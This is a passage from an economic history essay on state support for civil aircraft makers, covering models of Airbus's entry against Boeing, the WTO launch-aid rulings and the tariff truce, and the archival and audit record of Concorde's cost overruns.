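Suppose Airbus enters and drives out McDonnell Douglas. The market has two sellers before and after, so airlines gain nothing. Airbus earns the 16 that McDonnell Douglas used to earn, and the world is worse off by whatever Europe spent on development. Now suppose McDonnell Douglas would have left anyway. Airbus then turns a monopoly into a market with two sellers, which brings airlines 14 and Airbus 16 and costs Boeing 20. The world gains 10 before development costs. Airbus and Boeing share the market in both cases,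 and only the imagined alternative differs. (Real rivals aren't equal, of course. Boeing can lose a great deal when a strong competitor replaces a weak one.)

There is some evidence that McDonnell Douglas was failing in large aircraft independently of Airbus. It and Lockheed had each built a three-engined wide-bodied jet for a market that couldn't support both, and both lost money. DC-10 deliveries fell from 57 in 1973 to 14 in 1977, according to figures that Baldwin and Krugman reproduce, and Airbus delivered only 16 A300s in 1977. But McDonnell Douglas still delivered 44 smaller jets in 1984, and Airbus had no competing aircraft in that class until 1988. Seabright also argues that American regulators would probably have stopped Boeing from buying the company. The case that it would have left the market without Airbus is therefore fairly good for wide-bodied jets but much weaker for the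 rest of its business.

### Estimating demand from sales

Irwin and Pavcnik estimated the number that Baldwin and Krugman had to guess. They used the prices, sales, seating, range and weight of wide-bodied aircraft from 1969 to 1998 to estimate how airlines choose between them. Comparing prices with sales alone would mislead, because a better aircraft can cost more and still sell well. They therefore used price changes unrelated to an aircraft's quality, such as those caused by wages and the cost of aluminium, along with the features of rival aircraft. This correction nearly doubled the estimated effect of price.

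Irwin and Pavcnik estimated that a 1% rise in an aircraft's price cut its market share by an average of 2.9% in the early 1970s and 7.8% by the late 1990s. These estimates are compatible with Baldwin and Krugman's lower figure of 2%, which covered the A300 and 767 together, because an airline can switch between models much more easily than it can do without wide-bodied aircraft. Irwin and Pavcnik also estimated that the gap between price and production cost, ignoring learning, fell from 36% of the price to 15%. Competition had clearly become tougher even though the number of manufacturers fell. The growing stock of used aircraft may have contributed to this, along with Airbus.

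In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to cap direct government support for aircraft makers at 33% of an aircraft's development cost and to ban production subsidies. The agreement also required Airbus to repay its loans aircraft by aircraft, which gave it less reason to cut prices to win an order. Irwin and Pavcnik found that Boeing's and Airbus's prices were about 3.7% higher afterwards, after allowing for economic growth, oil prices, market concentration and the general trend. In their model, a rise in production costs of about 5% would have the same effect.

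If Irwin and Pavcnik are right, airlines had been receiving part of the subsidy as lower prices. But they compared the years before and after 1992 and had no control group of aircraft outside the agreement. Their estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, and it was as high as 9.4% with fewer controls. They acknowledged that they could never truly isolate the agreement's effect.

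### The A380

Their other exercise was a forecast, so later events provide a test. Irwin and Pavcnik added the A380 to the market of 1998, gave it its announced size, range and price, and assumed that its other qualities matched those of the Airbus A340. The number sold depended enormously on the discount:

| Discount from list price | A380s sold per year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 20% | 38 |
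| 30% | 177 |

The paper's main case assumed a 20% discount, which led to sales of 760 aircraft and about $140 billion in revenue over 20 years. The paper concluded that Airbus would probably recover the development cost, then estimated at $12 billion. Airbus expected airlines to buy 1,500 aircraft of this size, while Boeing expected them to buy about 700, which it thought was too few for the project to be profitable.

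Airbus delivered 251 A380s between 2007 and 2021, fewer than even Boeing had forecast, and then stopped making them. At a 20% discount, each A380 would have sold for about $184 million. If Airbus had earned the 15% margin that Irwin and Pavcnik estimated for wide-bodied aircraft in the late 1990s, 251 sales would have contributed about $7 billion towards development costs, compared with about $21 billion from 760 sales. The A380 would therefore have failed commercially even if Airbus had not overrun its original budget.

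The forecast went wrong partly because it kept the rest of the market as it was in 1998. A model based on past sales can't include aircraft that nobody has designed yet, and Boeing's 787 and Airbus's own A350 later let airlines fly long routes with two engines and far fewer seats to fill. Irwin and Pavcnik had foreseen part of this danger, because their model could capture competition between existing aircraft. At the 20% discount, they expected the A380 to take more of the long-range market from Airbus's A330 and A340 together than from the Boeing 747.

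### Airbus since the studies

The forecasts for the A300 were much more accurate. Airbus had delivered 57 A300s before 1979, and Irwin and Pavcnik give total sales of 481 by 1998, so it sold 424 over the forecast period, compared with the 398 Baldwin and Krugman predicted. That is impressively close for a model fitted mainly to a single year, and it supports their account of the market with Airbus in it, though how Boeing would have behaved as a monopolist remains an assumption.

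Airbus has grown far more than the A300's sales suggest. In 1970 Boeing had 60% of the world market and Douglas another 26%, according to American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*. Baldwin and Krugman's delivery figures put Airbus's share of large passenger jets at about 1% in 1974 and 18% in 1984. In October 2026 Airbus delivered 74 aircraft, according to Orient Aviation's *Airbus reports 74 deliveries for October* (2026), while Boeing delivered 46, according to CAPA's *Boeing reports 165 commercial aircraft orders and 46 deliveries for Oct-2026*. One month's deliveries are a rough guide, but Airbus is plainly no longer the junior competitor.

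Airbus is also profitable now, whereas Baldwin and Krugman described a company that had lost money consistently since its founding. For the first nine months of 2026, it reported an operating profit of €4.6 billion on revenue of €50.6 billion, according to ATC News' *Airbus reports Nine-Month 2026 results* (2026). It had 9,310 airliners on order, more than ten years' work at its 2026 target of 870 deliveries. To reach that target, Airbus would have to deliver a record 160 aircraft in December, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026).

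These results fit Neven and Seabright's expectation that Airbus would do well, but they don't give the taxpayer's return, which depends on when governments paid and were repaid. They also don't contradict Baldwin and Krugman. Of the 547 airliners Airbus delivered in those nine months, 428 belonged to the A320 family of smaller jets, which the 1988 model left out. Baldwin and Krugman warned that the A320 raised separate questions. If Mann was right that experience carries over, the A300 could have been a poor investment on its own and still have been worth making as preparation for the A320. None of the three studies tested whether Europe could have reached the A320 more cheaply by starting with a smaller aircraft.

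The 737 MAX makes the comparison harder still. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, so some of Airbus's present lead comes from Boeing's failure rather than from anything European governments paid for. But Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 in response to a new version of the A320, and without Airbus it might never have built the aircraft. Airlines would also have had almost no other supplier when a Boeing design failed. A second manufacturer protects airlines against such failures, but a model in which every aircraft works as planned gives that protection no value.

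### What the models leave out

Harris questioned Baldwin and Krugman's assumption that all the benefits of research stay inside the firm that pays for it. Mann also wanted to count the technological benefits to Europe of having an aircraft industry. Including these benefits would improve Europe's result, but neither commentator had an estimate of their size. Both also noted that American military work probably supported Boeing, which Baldwin and Krugman treated as unsubsidised.

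Counting profits by company also makes the gains look more neatly divided between countries than they are. As Seabright pointed out, Airbus has many subcontractors in the United States and Boeing has many in Europe. A European supplier to Boeing may lose business when Airbus wins an order.

The 1988 model reflects Airbus's internal politics only through a 17.2% cost disadvantage. That disadvantage could come from inexperience or from the expense of dividing work among several countries to satisfy their governments, and the model fits the 1984 figures equally well either way. The cause matters for policy because a disadvantage due to inexperience tends to disappear as experience grows, while experience may do nothing to reduce the expense of dividing the work.

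Luck is harder to account for, because the models are calibrated to a firm that has already won customers. Baldwin and Krugman required their model to give Airbus 39.6% of the market in 1984, so it can't show how likely that success was when governments committed their money. Estimating those odds would require including failed projects such as Concorde, Europe's other major aircraft venture of the period.

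Seabright asked whether only luck had spared Airbus the same fate, and thought the industry explained part of the difference. Aircraft have high fixed costs, production gets much cheaper with scale, and competing products differ less than they do in cars or precision instruments. Airlines mostly want to carry a given number of people a given distance safely, at reasonable speed and on as little fuel as possible. Because those needs don't change completely from year to year, a patient sponsor with a lot of money can work towards meeting them for a long time. This makes the success of Airbus less surprising, but the A380 failed in the same industry, with the same patient sponsors and far more experience.

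## World Trade Organization findings on Airbus launch aid

Baldwin and Krugman had to infer the subsidy to Airbus from the low return its backers seemed willing to accept. World Trade Organization (WTO) panels later examined the loan contracts themselves, in a case that the United States opened in 2004. They found that European governments had lent to Airbus at below-market interest rates and that Boeing had lost sales because of these loans.

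### How launch aid works

A launch-aid loan pays for developing one aircraft model, and the manufacturer repays it through a levy on each aircraft it delivers. The manufacturer owes nothing until deliveries begin, and if too few aircraft sell, it never repays the rest.

Suppose governments lend Airbus €1 billion today. Airbus expects to deliver 50 aircraft a year from the sixth year to the fifteenth, 500 in all, and the governments want 4% interest. The levy per aircraft, $L$, in millions of euros, then has to satisfy

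$$\sum_{t=6}^{15}\frac{50L}{1.04^{t}} = 1000$$

which gives a levy of €3 million.

A private investor would want more than 4%, because the aircraft might not sell. If the investor wanted 10%, the levy would have to be €5.2 million per aircraft. For the right to collect only €3 million per aircraft, the same investor would pay €572 million. Airbus received €1 billion, so the subsidy is €428 million.

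The table shows what happens at different levels of sales, spread evenly over the same ten years, if the levy stays at €3 million.

| Aircraft sold | Airbus pays in total | Value today at 4% | Value today at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | €750 million | €500 million | €286 million |
| 500 | €1,500 million | €1,000 million | €572 million |
| 875 | €2,625 million | €1,750 million | €1,001 million |

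If only half the expected aircraft sell, the governments get back €250 million less than they lent, or €500 million less in present value when discounted at their own 4% rate. Airbus owes them nothing more, whereas an ordinary lender could claim the shortfall from Airbus's other earnings.

Airbus still stands to lose its own money. The 1992 agreement capped launch aid at 33% of an aircraft's development cost, so if €1 billion of aid reached that cap, Airbus would have to find about €2 billion elsewhere.

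If Airbus sells between 500 and 875 aircraft, European governments can truthfully say that it repaid them with interest, and Boeing can truthfully say that it received a subsidy. Much of the public argument about launch aid is between these two compatible claims.

Launch aid works more like the entry subsidy in Krugman's payoff table than like a payment for each aircraft sold. It makes starting a project cheaper, but the levy adds €3 million to Airbus's cost for each sale. Launch aid should therefore mainly affect which aircraft Airbus launches and when, and the WTO case depended largely on that effect.

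### The rulings of 2010 and 2011

The 1992 agreement allowed European governments to make these loans and the US government to fund a certain amount of research that benefited Boeing. On 6 October 2004, the United States withdrew from the agreement and filed a WTO complaint (DS316) against the support Airbus had received over its whole history. The EU filed its own complaint about Boeing the same day. In *WTO Airbus Case*, a statement on the 2011 ruling, the European Commission protested that the United States was attacking support it had previously agreed to.

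WTO law prohibits only some subsidies. The complaining country must first show that a government provided money, or something equivalent, on better terms than the market would have offered. If the government made that support conditional on exports, it must withdraw the support whether or not it harmed anyone. For most other subsidies, the complaining country must also show harm to its own interests, such as lost sales.

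The panel published its report in June 2010 and largely sided with the United States. It also found that the German, Spanish and British loans for the A380 were prohibited export subsidies. In May 2011 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, overturned the export-subsidy finding but upheld the core findings that launch aid was a subsidy, that it had enabled Airbus to bring out its aircraft when and as it did, and that it had cost Boeing sales.

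Both sides claimed victory. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) titled its summary *WTO Appellate Body Confirms Landmark Decision Against $18 Billion in European Subsidies*. The $18 billion was USTR's own total, and about $15 billion of it was launch aid, which had gone to every model Airbus had built in 40 years. The other $3 billion included more than $1 billion of French and German share purchases, new land for a factory in Hamburg and a longer runway in Bremen. USTR counted hundreds of lost Boeing sales to airlines including easyJet, Iberia, Emirates and Qantas.

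The European Commission emphasised the points on which the United States had lost. The Appellate Body had dismissed the export-subsidy claim entirely and cleared some French infrastructure and a transfer of shares in the aircraft maker Dassault. It had also chosen a lending benchmark closer to the European one, which reduced the estimated subsidy. The Commission accepted that launch aid might contain "an element of subsidy", but put it far below the $15 to $20 billion the United States alleged.

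The Commission was right about the amount. USTR's $15 billion is the face value of the loans, which corresponds to the €1 billion in the example, not the €428 million. But the Commission also called the economic effect very limited, which is hard to reconcile with the finding about launches, because a subsidy that is small next to the cost of an aircraft can still determine whether a company builds it.

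In the parallel case, a WTO panel found that Boeing had also received unlawful support, through export tax breaks, federal research programmes and tax cuts in Washington State.

### The A350 and the 2018 ruling

The EU had until 1 December 2011 to withdraw the subsidies or remove the harm they caused. It listed 36 steps it had taken. The United States replied that most of them amounted to waiting for time to pass, and pointed out that France, Germany, Spain and Britain had since made new loans for the A350.

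The dispute over whether the EU had complied lasted until May 2018, when the Appellate Body issued its second report, WTO's *European Communities and Certain Member States* (2018). Much of it deals with the interest rate a private lender would have charged for the A350 loans. The panel had built this rate from two parts:

$$\text{market rate} = \text{company's borrowing rate} + \text{risk premium for the project}$$

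For the borrowing rate, the panel looked at the yield on a bond issued by EADS, then Airbus's parent company. The risk premium was harder to settle because a bondholder gets paid even if an aircraft fails, whereas a launch-aid lender may not. Each side commissioned a finance expert to estimate it. The Appellate Body upheld the conclusion that Airbus had paid less than the market rate. The panel had also rejected American claims that the A380 and A350 loans were tied to exports, so the loans were not classed as prohibited subsidies.

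The panel had said that Airbus would not be selling the A320, A330 or A380 without past launch aid loans, and that the EU therefore still had harm to remove. The Appellate Body disagreed. It reasoned that a government can't withdraw a subsidy that no longer exists, so the EU had no further duty over subsidies that had expired before December 2011. It reversed the findings of harm in the market for single-aisle jets, where the A320 competes with the Boeing 737.

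This relieved the EU of responsibility for the A320, the most valuable product launch aid had helped create. The A320 entered service in 1988, 16 years before the United States complained, and now accounts for most of Airbus's deliveries. WTO law therefore does little to deter governments from supporting a champion early, because the champion keeps the market it won if the subsidy has expired by the time a rival completes a case.

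The remaining findings covered larger aircraft. The Appellate Body agreed that Airbus could not have launched the A350 as and when it did, or kept bringing the A380 to market, without the A380 and A350 loans. It also agreed that Boeing had lost significant sales as a result of the loans. The A380 loans also helped the A350 indirectly, the kind of carry-over that Catherine Mann had raised in criticizing the 1988 simulation.

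The finding that Airbus would not have built the A350 "as and when it did" without launch aid is weaker than it may sound. It is true if Airbus would never have built the plane, but also if Airbus would have built it three years later or with a less ambitious design. These possibilities have very different implications for airlines and for Boeing, and the WTO didn't have to decide between them.

### Tariffs, a truce and a new loan

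When a country fails to comply with a ruling, the WTO can authorise the other side to raise tariffs. It let the United States raise tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods in 2019 and the EU on $4 billion of American goods in 2020, as Air Freight News reported. Both sides set rates of 15% for aircraft and 25% for other products, according to EUbusiness. American importers paid about $2.2 billion in duties on goods such as wine and cheese, and European importers paid about $1.1 billion on goods such as nuts, tobacco and tractors.

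None of this money went to Boeing or Airbus as compensation, or back to the taxpayers who had financed the aircraft. The tariffs worked, if at all, by giving winemakers and distillers a reason to lobby their governments for a settlement.

In July 2020 Airbus agreed with France and Spain to raise the interest on their A350 loans to what the WTO considered a market rate. The United States did not lift its tariffs in response. In June 2021 the United States and the European Union agreed to suspend all their tariffs in the dispute for five years and said they would finance large civil aircraft only on market terms.

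The five years ended in July 2026 without a settlement. The EU then suspended its tariffs again from 11 July, this time with no end date. The official reasons, reported in Gafta's circular for grain traders, *EU-US Boeing Airbus dispute*, were that the United States had not reimposed its own tariffs and that the facts and law behind the dispute had not changed. The EU can revisit the suspension at any time. Britain confirmed in its *Notice on the cooperative framework for Large Civil Aircraft* (2026) that its separate arrangement with Washington would continue.

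In June 2026 the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, announced €3 billion of financing for Airbus, a record for the bank. Its president presented the loan as a step towards European autonomy, according to Euronews' *Airbus loan shows Europe reclaiming strategic autonomy, EIB chief says* (2026). In July Boeing asked the US government to press for details, according to Rogelberg's *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (2026). On 26 October the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that his office still had no details and that the loan risked breaking the 2021 agreement.

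An EU spokesperson answered that the money would support research across civil aviation, defence and security, and was "not launch aid for a specific new aircraft program", according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026). That may well be true, but the loan could still be a subsidy. If Airbus must repay it whatever happens, the governments carry much less risk than they did with the A380, but a public bank that can borrow cheaply may still offer a rate that no commercial lender would match. Whether the loan meets the 2021 commitment depends on that rate, which Greer can't check without seeing the terms.

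The loan is also hard to defend as help for an infant industry. Airbus is 56 years old and profitable, with a long order book, and could presumably borrow €3 billion from private lenders. The European loan therefore probably benefits Airbus substantially only if its terms are better than the market's.

### What Airbus repaid

No complete public account shows what each government lent Airbus and what it got back. The published WTO reports omit confidential business information, and governments usually keep the contracts secret. Airbus has said that it repaid more than it received, which could be true even if taxpayers did not earn a fair return. In the worked example, Airbus repays 50% more than it borrowed when sales go to plan, and the loan is still a large subsidy.

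The return must also have varied widely between aircraft. A levy on the A320 family, which has sold in the thousands, would have brought in far more than governments expected if it continued after the loan was repaid. The A300 probably lost money for its backers, as the 1988 simulation suggested.

The A380 was the clearest loss. Germany had lent roughly €940 million for it, and about €600 million was still outstanding when Airbus announced in 2019 that it would stop production. Airbus had delivered 234 A380s by then and had 17 left to build. If each of those 17 repaid as much of the loan as the earlier aircraft had on average, they would repay only about €25 million in total. Because repayment depended on deliveries, the rest did not fall due when production ended, and German taxpayers bore most of the loss on the loan. Airbus did not breach its contract, since launch aid is meant to work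 this way when an aircraft fails.

Governments also kept supporting Airbus long after it had established itself. The company became profitable in the mid-1990s, yet governments financed the A380 and then the A350. The WTO panel found that Airbus could not have launched the A350 at the end of 2006 without launch aid. Airbus may have grown dependent on public money and taken larger risks because of it. Or perhaps no company could comfortably finance two such aircraft in a row, in which case the A350 loans partly paid for the consequences of the A380. Under either explanation, the support went beyond the temporary loans that the infant-industry argument would justify.

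### Why airlines bought the aircraft

In its early years, Airbus mostly avoided building whatever its government sponsors wanted, a risk for any company that expects governments to cover its losses. Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* (2025) credits Roger Béteille, the engineer who led the A300 programme.

The A300 began as a 300-seat aircraft. Béteille talked to potential customers and learned that Air France and Lufthansa wanted something smaller, so Airbus redesigned it for 225 to 250 passengers. The smaller aircraft no longer needed an expensive new Rolls-Royce engine, and Airbus chose a cheaper American one. Britain left the project in response and later returned with a smaller share. The British company Hawker Siddeley continued to design and build the wings.

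The engine decision is the best evidence that Airbus could resist political direction. Britain, one of the project's three founding governments, withdrew over it, but Béteille's team went ahead because airlines cared more about the engine's price than where it was made. It also helped that France and West Germany were willing to continue without Britain. A consortium that needed every member's consent would probably have kept the Rolls-Royce engine and the larger aircraft that went with it.

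Governments influenced who built what. French firms made the cockpit and control systems, German firms made fuselage sections, and Spain made the horizontal tail. This division has lasted with small changes. But Airbus kept marketing, procurement and design under central control, so an airline dealt with a single supplier instead of several national ones. Béteille made English the working language and banned metric measurements to make the aircraft easier to sell in the United States.

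Airbus also played down its nationality abroad. It kept the French and German embassies out of its American sales campaign, to their annoyance, and told airlines that American parts made up a third of the A300's value. (Its later sales methods were less admirable, and ended in a large bribery settlement.)

Airbus needed subsidy as well as good management. Air France, then state-owned, placed the first order, for six aircraft, in 1971, and sales remained poor for years. In 1977 Airbus won its first American customer by letting Eastern Airlines try four A300s, with three spare engines, for one dollar. Eastern liked their fuel economy and low noise. Works in Progress notes that a normal private company couldn't have offered such terms. Public money sustained Airbus through the years of poor sales and made the trial possible, but Eastern would have had no reason to keep a bad aircraft.

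The A320 followed a similar pattern. Airbus aimed it at airlines that needed to replace ageing Boeing 727s and Douglas DC-9s. It was the first airliner with full digital fly-by-wire controls, in which the pilot's commands travel to the wings and tail as electrical signals instead of through cables. This reduced weight and maintenance. Airbus again relied on French and British orders at first, then added a smaller version, the A319, and a larger one, the A321. All three shared a cockpit design, so an airline could run them together.

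Works in Progress identifies attention to customers as the biggest single reason for Airbus's success. The early history supports this, but the explanation covers only one company and was written after that company had succeeded. It fits the A380 less well. Airbus had decades of contact with airlines by then, and many of them were enthusiastic about flying large aircraft between major hubs. But by the time the A380 entered service in 2007, passengers were willing to pay more for direct flights. Airbus never came close to recovering the development costs, which *How Airbus took off* puts at $25 billion. Listening to customers protects a champion from building an aircraft that only ministers want, but it helps less when customers are wrong about what they will need in ten years.

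### Harm to Boeing and the public interest

The WTO panel counted easyJet's choice of Airbus as a loss to Boeing. It did not have to count what easyJet and its passengers saved, because WTO subsidy law protects the complaining country's industry, not airlines. A full assessment would weigh those savings against the cost to European taxpayers, which was the aim of the simulations.

The rulings are good evidence that governments lent on generous terms, since judges examined the contracts and both sides could challenge the figures. They are also fairly good evidence that the loans changed which aircraft Airbus could offer, and when. But harm to a rival doesn't show whether a subsidy was successful or wasteful. In strategic trade theory, Europe gains by taking profit from Boeing. The A320 and the A380 both took sales from Boeing, but the A320 became the basis of a profitable company while the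 A380 lost billions.

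## Archives and audits of Concorde

The Airbus rulings depended on the terms of loans, so the WTO panels had little reason to ask what ministers expected when they made the loans. For Concorde, historians can answer that question from Britain's Cabinet papers. Owen's *Concorde* (2002) reprints several of these papers alongside a 1998 discussion among people who worked on the project. British ministers knew before they signed that the aircraft would probably lose money.

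The French side is harder to study. Sakade's *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage* reconstructs the negotiations of the early 1970s from British files, which record what French ministers told the British government but not their discussions among themselves.

### A treaty with no way out

R. A. Butler, the deputy prime minister, gave the Cabinet forecasts for Concorde in November 1962. Development would cost £150 million, with a margin of at least £20 million either way, and Britain and France would each pay half. Each aircraft would cost £3 million to build. Adding nearly £1 million to the price would recover the development cost if 170 aircraft sold, but Butler's paper forecast sales "substantially less than 170", so by the government's figures the project would not break even.

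The manufacturers wanted public money for nearly all the development. The state airline BOAC, later part of British Airways, would have preferred not to commit, and the government agreed to cover its risk. Peter Baldwin, then in the Cabinet secretariat, recalled that the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, settled the matter by saying he would not let de Gaulle build the aircraft alone.

The treaty of 29 November 1962 has seven short articles. Britain and France agreed to share the work, the spending and the proceeds of sales equally. They set no limit on cost, no stage at which either could stop, and no procedure for leaving. The July draft had covered only feasibility studies, for which the Treasury allowed £50,000.

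Nobody has found a document that explains the missing exit clause. Christopher Benjamin, private secretary to successive aviation ministers, looked for one but could cite only a remark by Peter Thorneycroft, who did most of the negotiating, that you could not start something this big with the French by assuming you would stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, heard from colleagues that the omission was deliberate because the British expected the French to back out. Aubrey Jones, who had suggested a joint aircraft to France in 1959, said more frankly that he wanted a partner because the Treasury would find a shared project difficult to cancel. These accounts are memories from more than 35 years later, but Jones had little to gain by inventing his.

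In strategic trade theory, a commitment like the treaty is useful if it persuades a rival to stay out. It did not have that effect. In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to a supersonic airliner of its own. According to Sakade, he did so partly because he was determined not to lose to de Gaulle.

### The attempt to cancel in 1964

Labour won the British election of October 1964 and announced ten days after taking office that it wanted to re-examine Concorde urgently. Three senior ministers, two of whom favoured cancelling, had in effect made the decision without a new appraisal of the project. They had not consulted Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister, who then had to explain the decision in Paris.

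France refused to stop work on Concorde and left open the possibility of suing at the International Court of Justice. The British government's lawyers advised that Britain would lose and might owe about £200 million in damages, which would have to cover France's losses from the British withdrawal. As Denza put it, the French would have had all the credit while the British paid half the bill. In January 1965 the government said it would stand by the treaty.

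The witnesses disagree about whether France would have sued. Handel Davies, a British official who knew his French counterparts well, was sure they meant to. Jenkins later heard from senior sources, but could not verify, that the French were making their last protest and would have let the project die. M. J. Michell, who worked on Concorde at the trade department, gathered many years later that the French ministry's own lawyers had expected to lose. If Michell was right, both governments had been advised that they would lose the case.

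### How the estimate grew

The table compares the development estimate at each main review with the final cost of about £1,100 million. Most estimates come from ministers' answers to Parliament, printed in Hansard (1967), Hansard (1973) and Hansard (1975). The July 1967 figure comes from a confidential brief to the prime minister.

| Review | Estimate for both countries (£ million) | Share of final cost | British decision |
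| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1962 | 150–170 | 14–15% | Sign the treaty |
| October 1964 to January 1965 | 280 | 25% | Try to leave, then stay |
| June 1966 | 500 | 45% | Continue |
| July 1967 to January 1968 | 550–600 | 50–55% | Continue, and seek conditions for stopping |
| July to September 1970 | 730 | 66% | Continue until flight tests |
| November to December 1971 | 885 | 80% | Continue |
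| March to July 1974 | 1,070 | 97% | Finish 16 aircraft and stop |

These totals are not in constant prices, because officials added past spending, at the prices paid at the time, to future spending at current prices (Hansard, 1974). Inflation accounts for part of the rise, but not most of it. The £730 million estimate was equivalent to £480 million at 1962 prices (Hansard, 1969), so the real cost had already tripled. By 1973 the estimate was £1,065 million. An account from San José State University attributes about a third of the increase to inflation, a fifth to errors in the first estimates and a third to extra development work. That would put the real cost at about four and a half to five times the original estimate.

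Nick Gardner, who prepared cost estimates in the ministry, gave an example of how the extra work arose. The aircraft became heavier and needed a larger wheel, which did not fit inside the wing. A bulge in the wing made room for it but increased air resistance, so the aircraft needed more fuel, a stronger structure to carry it, and then an even larger wheel. Engineers redesigned the aircraft at least twice. Costs also rose in 1965, when Britain cancelled the TSR-2, the military aircraft from which Concorde's engine came, and the Concorde programme had to pay the whole cost of developing the engine.

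Including production and support, Concorde cost British taxpayers about £880 million, and Britain and France together more than £1,700 million. The manufacturers built two prototypes, two pre-production models and 16 production aircraft. British Airways and Air France bought nine of the production aircraft and later received five more almost free. No other airline took one. At the peak, in 1967, 16 airlines held 74 "options", which only reserved places in the delivery queue. George Edwards, who ran the British manufacturer, called them phoney orders.

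### Henderson's "Two British Errors"

David Henderson, the best-known critic of these decisions, had been chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation in the 1960s. In "Two British Errors" (1977), he weighed the costs and benefits of Concorde and the Advanced Gas-Cooled Reactor, a British nuclear power station design. Such an analysis states every year's costs and revenues in the same prices and usually charges interest on the money tied up. Henderson concluded that the two programmes together had lost £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, which Kelsey (2023), in *When Missions Fail*, converts to about £33 billion in 2023 prices.

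Henderson blamed the way ministers got their advice. State engineers who favoured the projects monopolised that advice, and doubts did not spread because civil servants respected departmental boundaries. Because advice was anonymous, no official felt personally responsible for it.

Kelsey checked this account against the National Archives and found it largely right about the 1950s and 1960s. The two officials who ran Concorde from the mid-1960s into the early 1970s were both aeronautical engineers from the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the state laboratory where the British project began. They kept defending it after other senior officials in their ministry wanted it cancelled. But theirs was never the only view in government. In 1962 the Treasury was already certain that costs would rise and doubted that Concorde could compete with ordinary jets.

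Ministers also concealed officials' advice from the Cabinet. In the summer of 1970, officials at the Ministry of Technology told their new minister, Geoffrey Rippon, that Concorde was "not an economic project" and that stopping would save about £150 million. Officials at the Board of Trade, which was responsible for the state airlines, advised their minister to argue for cancellation. Rippon instead told the Cabinet that it was too early to judge, and the Board of Trade's paper avoided the question. "If anything, ministers hoodwinked the Cabinet," Kelsey writes. This episode does not fit Henderson's account of officials misleading ministers.

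Parliament knew still less. In February 1967 a minister told MPs that he was "not prepared to give estimates of the construction costs per aircraft" (Hansard, 1967). That July the Cabinet Secretary, Burke Trend, warned the prime minister that development would cost £550 million to £600 million and that even this might be too low. In January 1969 the technology minister, Tony Benn, was still referring MPs to the £500 million announced in 1966, and said only that the estimate had since "risen substantially" (Hansard, 1969). In May he published a new figure of £730 million.

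In 1967, Peter Champion, an analyst at Concorde's British manufacturer, the British Aircraft Corporation, used the history of other aircraft to predict Concorde's final weight, timetable and cost. He predicted a weight of 400,000 pounds, and the actual figure was 405,000. Champion recalled that the managing director phoned and told him to tear up the paper, but later accepted the analysis. This is Champion's own account of his work, but it suggests that the overrun was foreseeable.

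Kelsey notes that the aircraft industry at first resisted the idea of a supersonic airliner because it doubted the profits, so capture by a firm is a poor description of Concorde's early stages. The firms lobbied for the project only later. In late 1973 they asked for another £150 million to develop an improved version, and said they would sell at least 130 of them. Officials from five departments and offices rejected the forecast and recommended spending the minimum.

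Kelsey takes such refusals as evidence against Henderson's view that the government had learned nothing. That is fair, since officials had assumed in the mid-1960s that 150 aircraft would be built. But the government learned late. By the end of 1974, the two governments had already spent £853 million on development, more than three-quarters of the eventual total.

Parliamentary committees reached their conclusions even later. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, reported in 1973 that the decision to carry the project through in a single stage had left officials no points at which to withdraw. In 1981, five years after Concorde began carrying passengers, the Commons Industry and Trade Committee concluded that it "had acquired a life of its own and was out of control".

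### Why operating profits don't show that Concorde paid

British Airways bought five Concordes for £164 million with state capital. It expected to lose money on them, and by March 1978 the government had missed about £20 million in dividends on that capital, according to Hansard. In 1979 the government wrote off £160 million of the purchase price in return for 80% of any future surplus. The two governments then divided the unsold aircraft, giving each airline seven. In 1984 British Airways paid £16.5 million for the stock of spare parts, took over the cost of technical support from the government and kept all later profits. Air France took over its own support costs in 1987.

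These terms greatly changed the accounts. Gordon Davidson, who first ran Concorde at British Airways, had to charge £16.4 million a year for the cost of the aircraft. Brian Walpole, who ran it from 1982, had no such charge. His team also raised fares, after a survey found that passengers overestimated what they were paying, and concentrated on the New York route, and the operation became profitable.

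That profit shows that British Airways was right to keep flying aircraft it already had. For the whole project to have paid for itself, the surplus would also have had to cover the £880 million that taxpayers had spent, with interest. Walpole argued that the state recovered some of its money when it privatised British Airways in 1987, because Concorde accounted for about a tenth of the sale price of nearly £1 billion. Even if he was right, the state recovered only about £100 million, or 11% of what it had spent, and inflation had made a 1987 pound worth far less than a 1960s pound.

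### Landing rights, oil and Airbus

Pan American and TWA dropped their options on Concorde in January 1973, and by the end of that year the manufacturers expected the existing design to sell only about 40. Concorde's defenders often blame the United States for its poor sales, but the authority that ran New York's Kennedy Airport did not ban the aircraft until March 1976. Flights there began in November 1977, after the airlines had won in court, so the ban kept them off their best route for more than a year. The manufacturers had worried about American noise rules before the ban, so the prospect of restrictions may have put some buyers off. Gordon Lewis, an engine designer on the project, thought that two or three times as many flights might have led airports to stop Concorde altogether.

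The oil shock also came too late to explain Pan American's withdrawal, since it began in October 1973, nine months afterwards. It did worsen Concorde's economics, because fuel made up half of the aircraft's take-off weight and passengers and cargo only 6%. But Trend had warned in 1966, when oil was cheap, that Concorde would cost 25 to 35% more to operate than ordinary jets.

The claim that Concorde prepared the way for Airbus is more plausible and harder to test. Guy Smith, a former marketing director at Rolls-Royce, said that Concorde equipped French industry to build large airliners and that the British taught the French how to support airlines after a sale. Jean Rech, an engineer on the French side, cited gains in computing, test equipment and experience of working across borders. Both had spent years on the project, and neither put a value on the benefit.

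A 1971 British survey of Concorde's suppliers found that most were doing fairly straightforward work. It concluded that the evidence for spin-offs was too weak to justify large projects. The survey was too early to detect any effect on Airbus, and it did not cover the design teams in Toulouse, where such an effect would be strongest.

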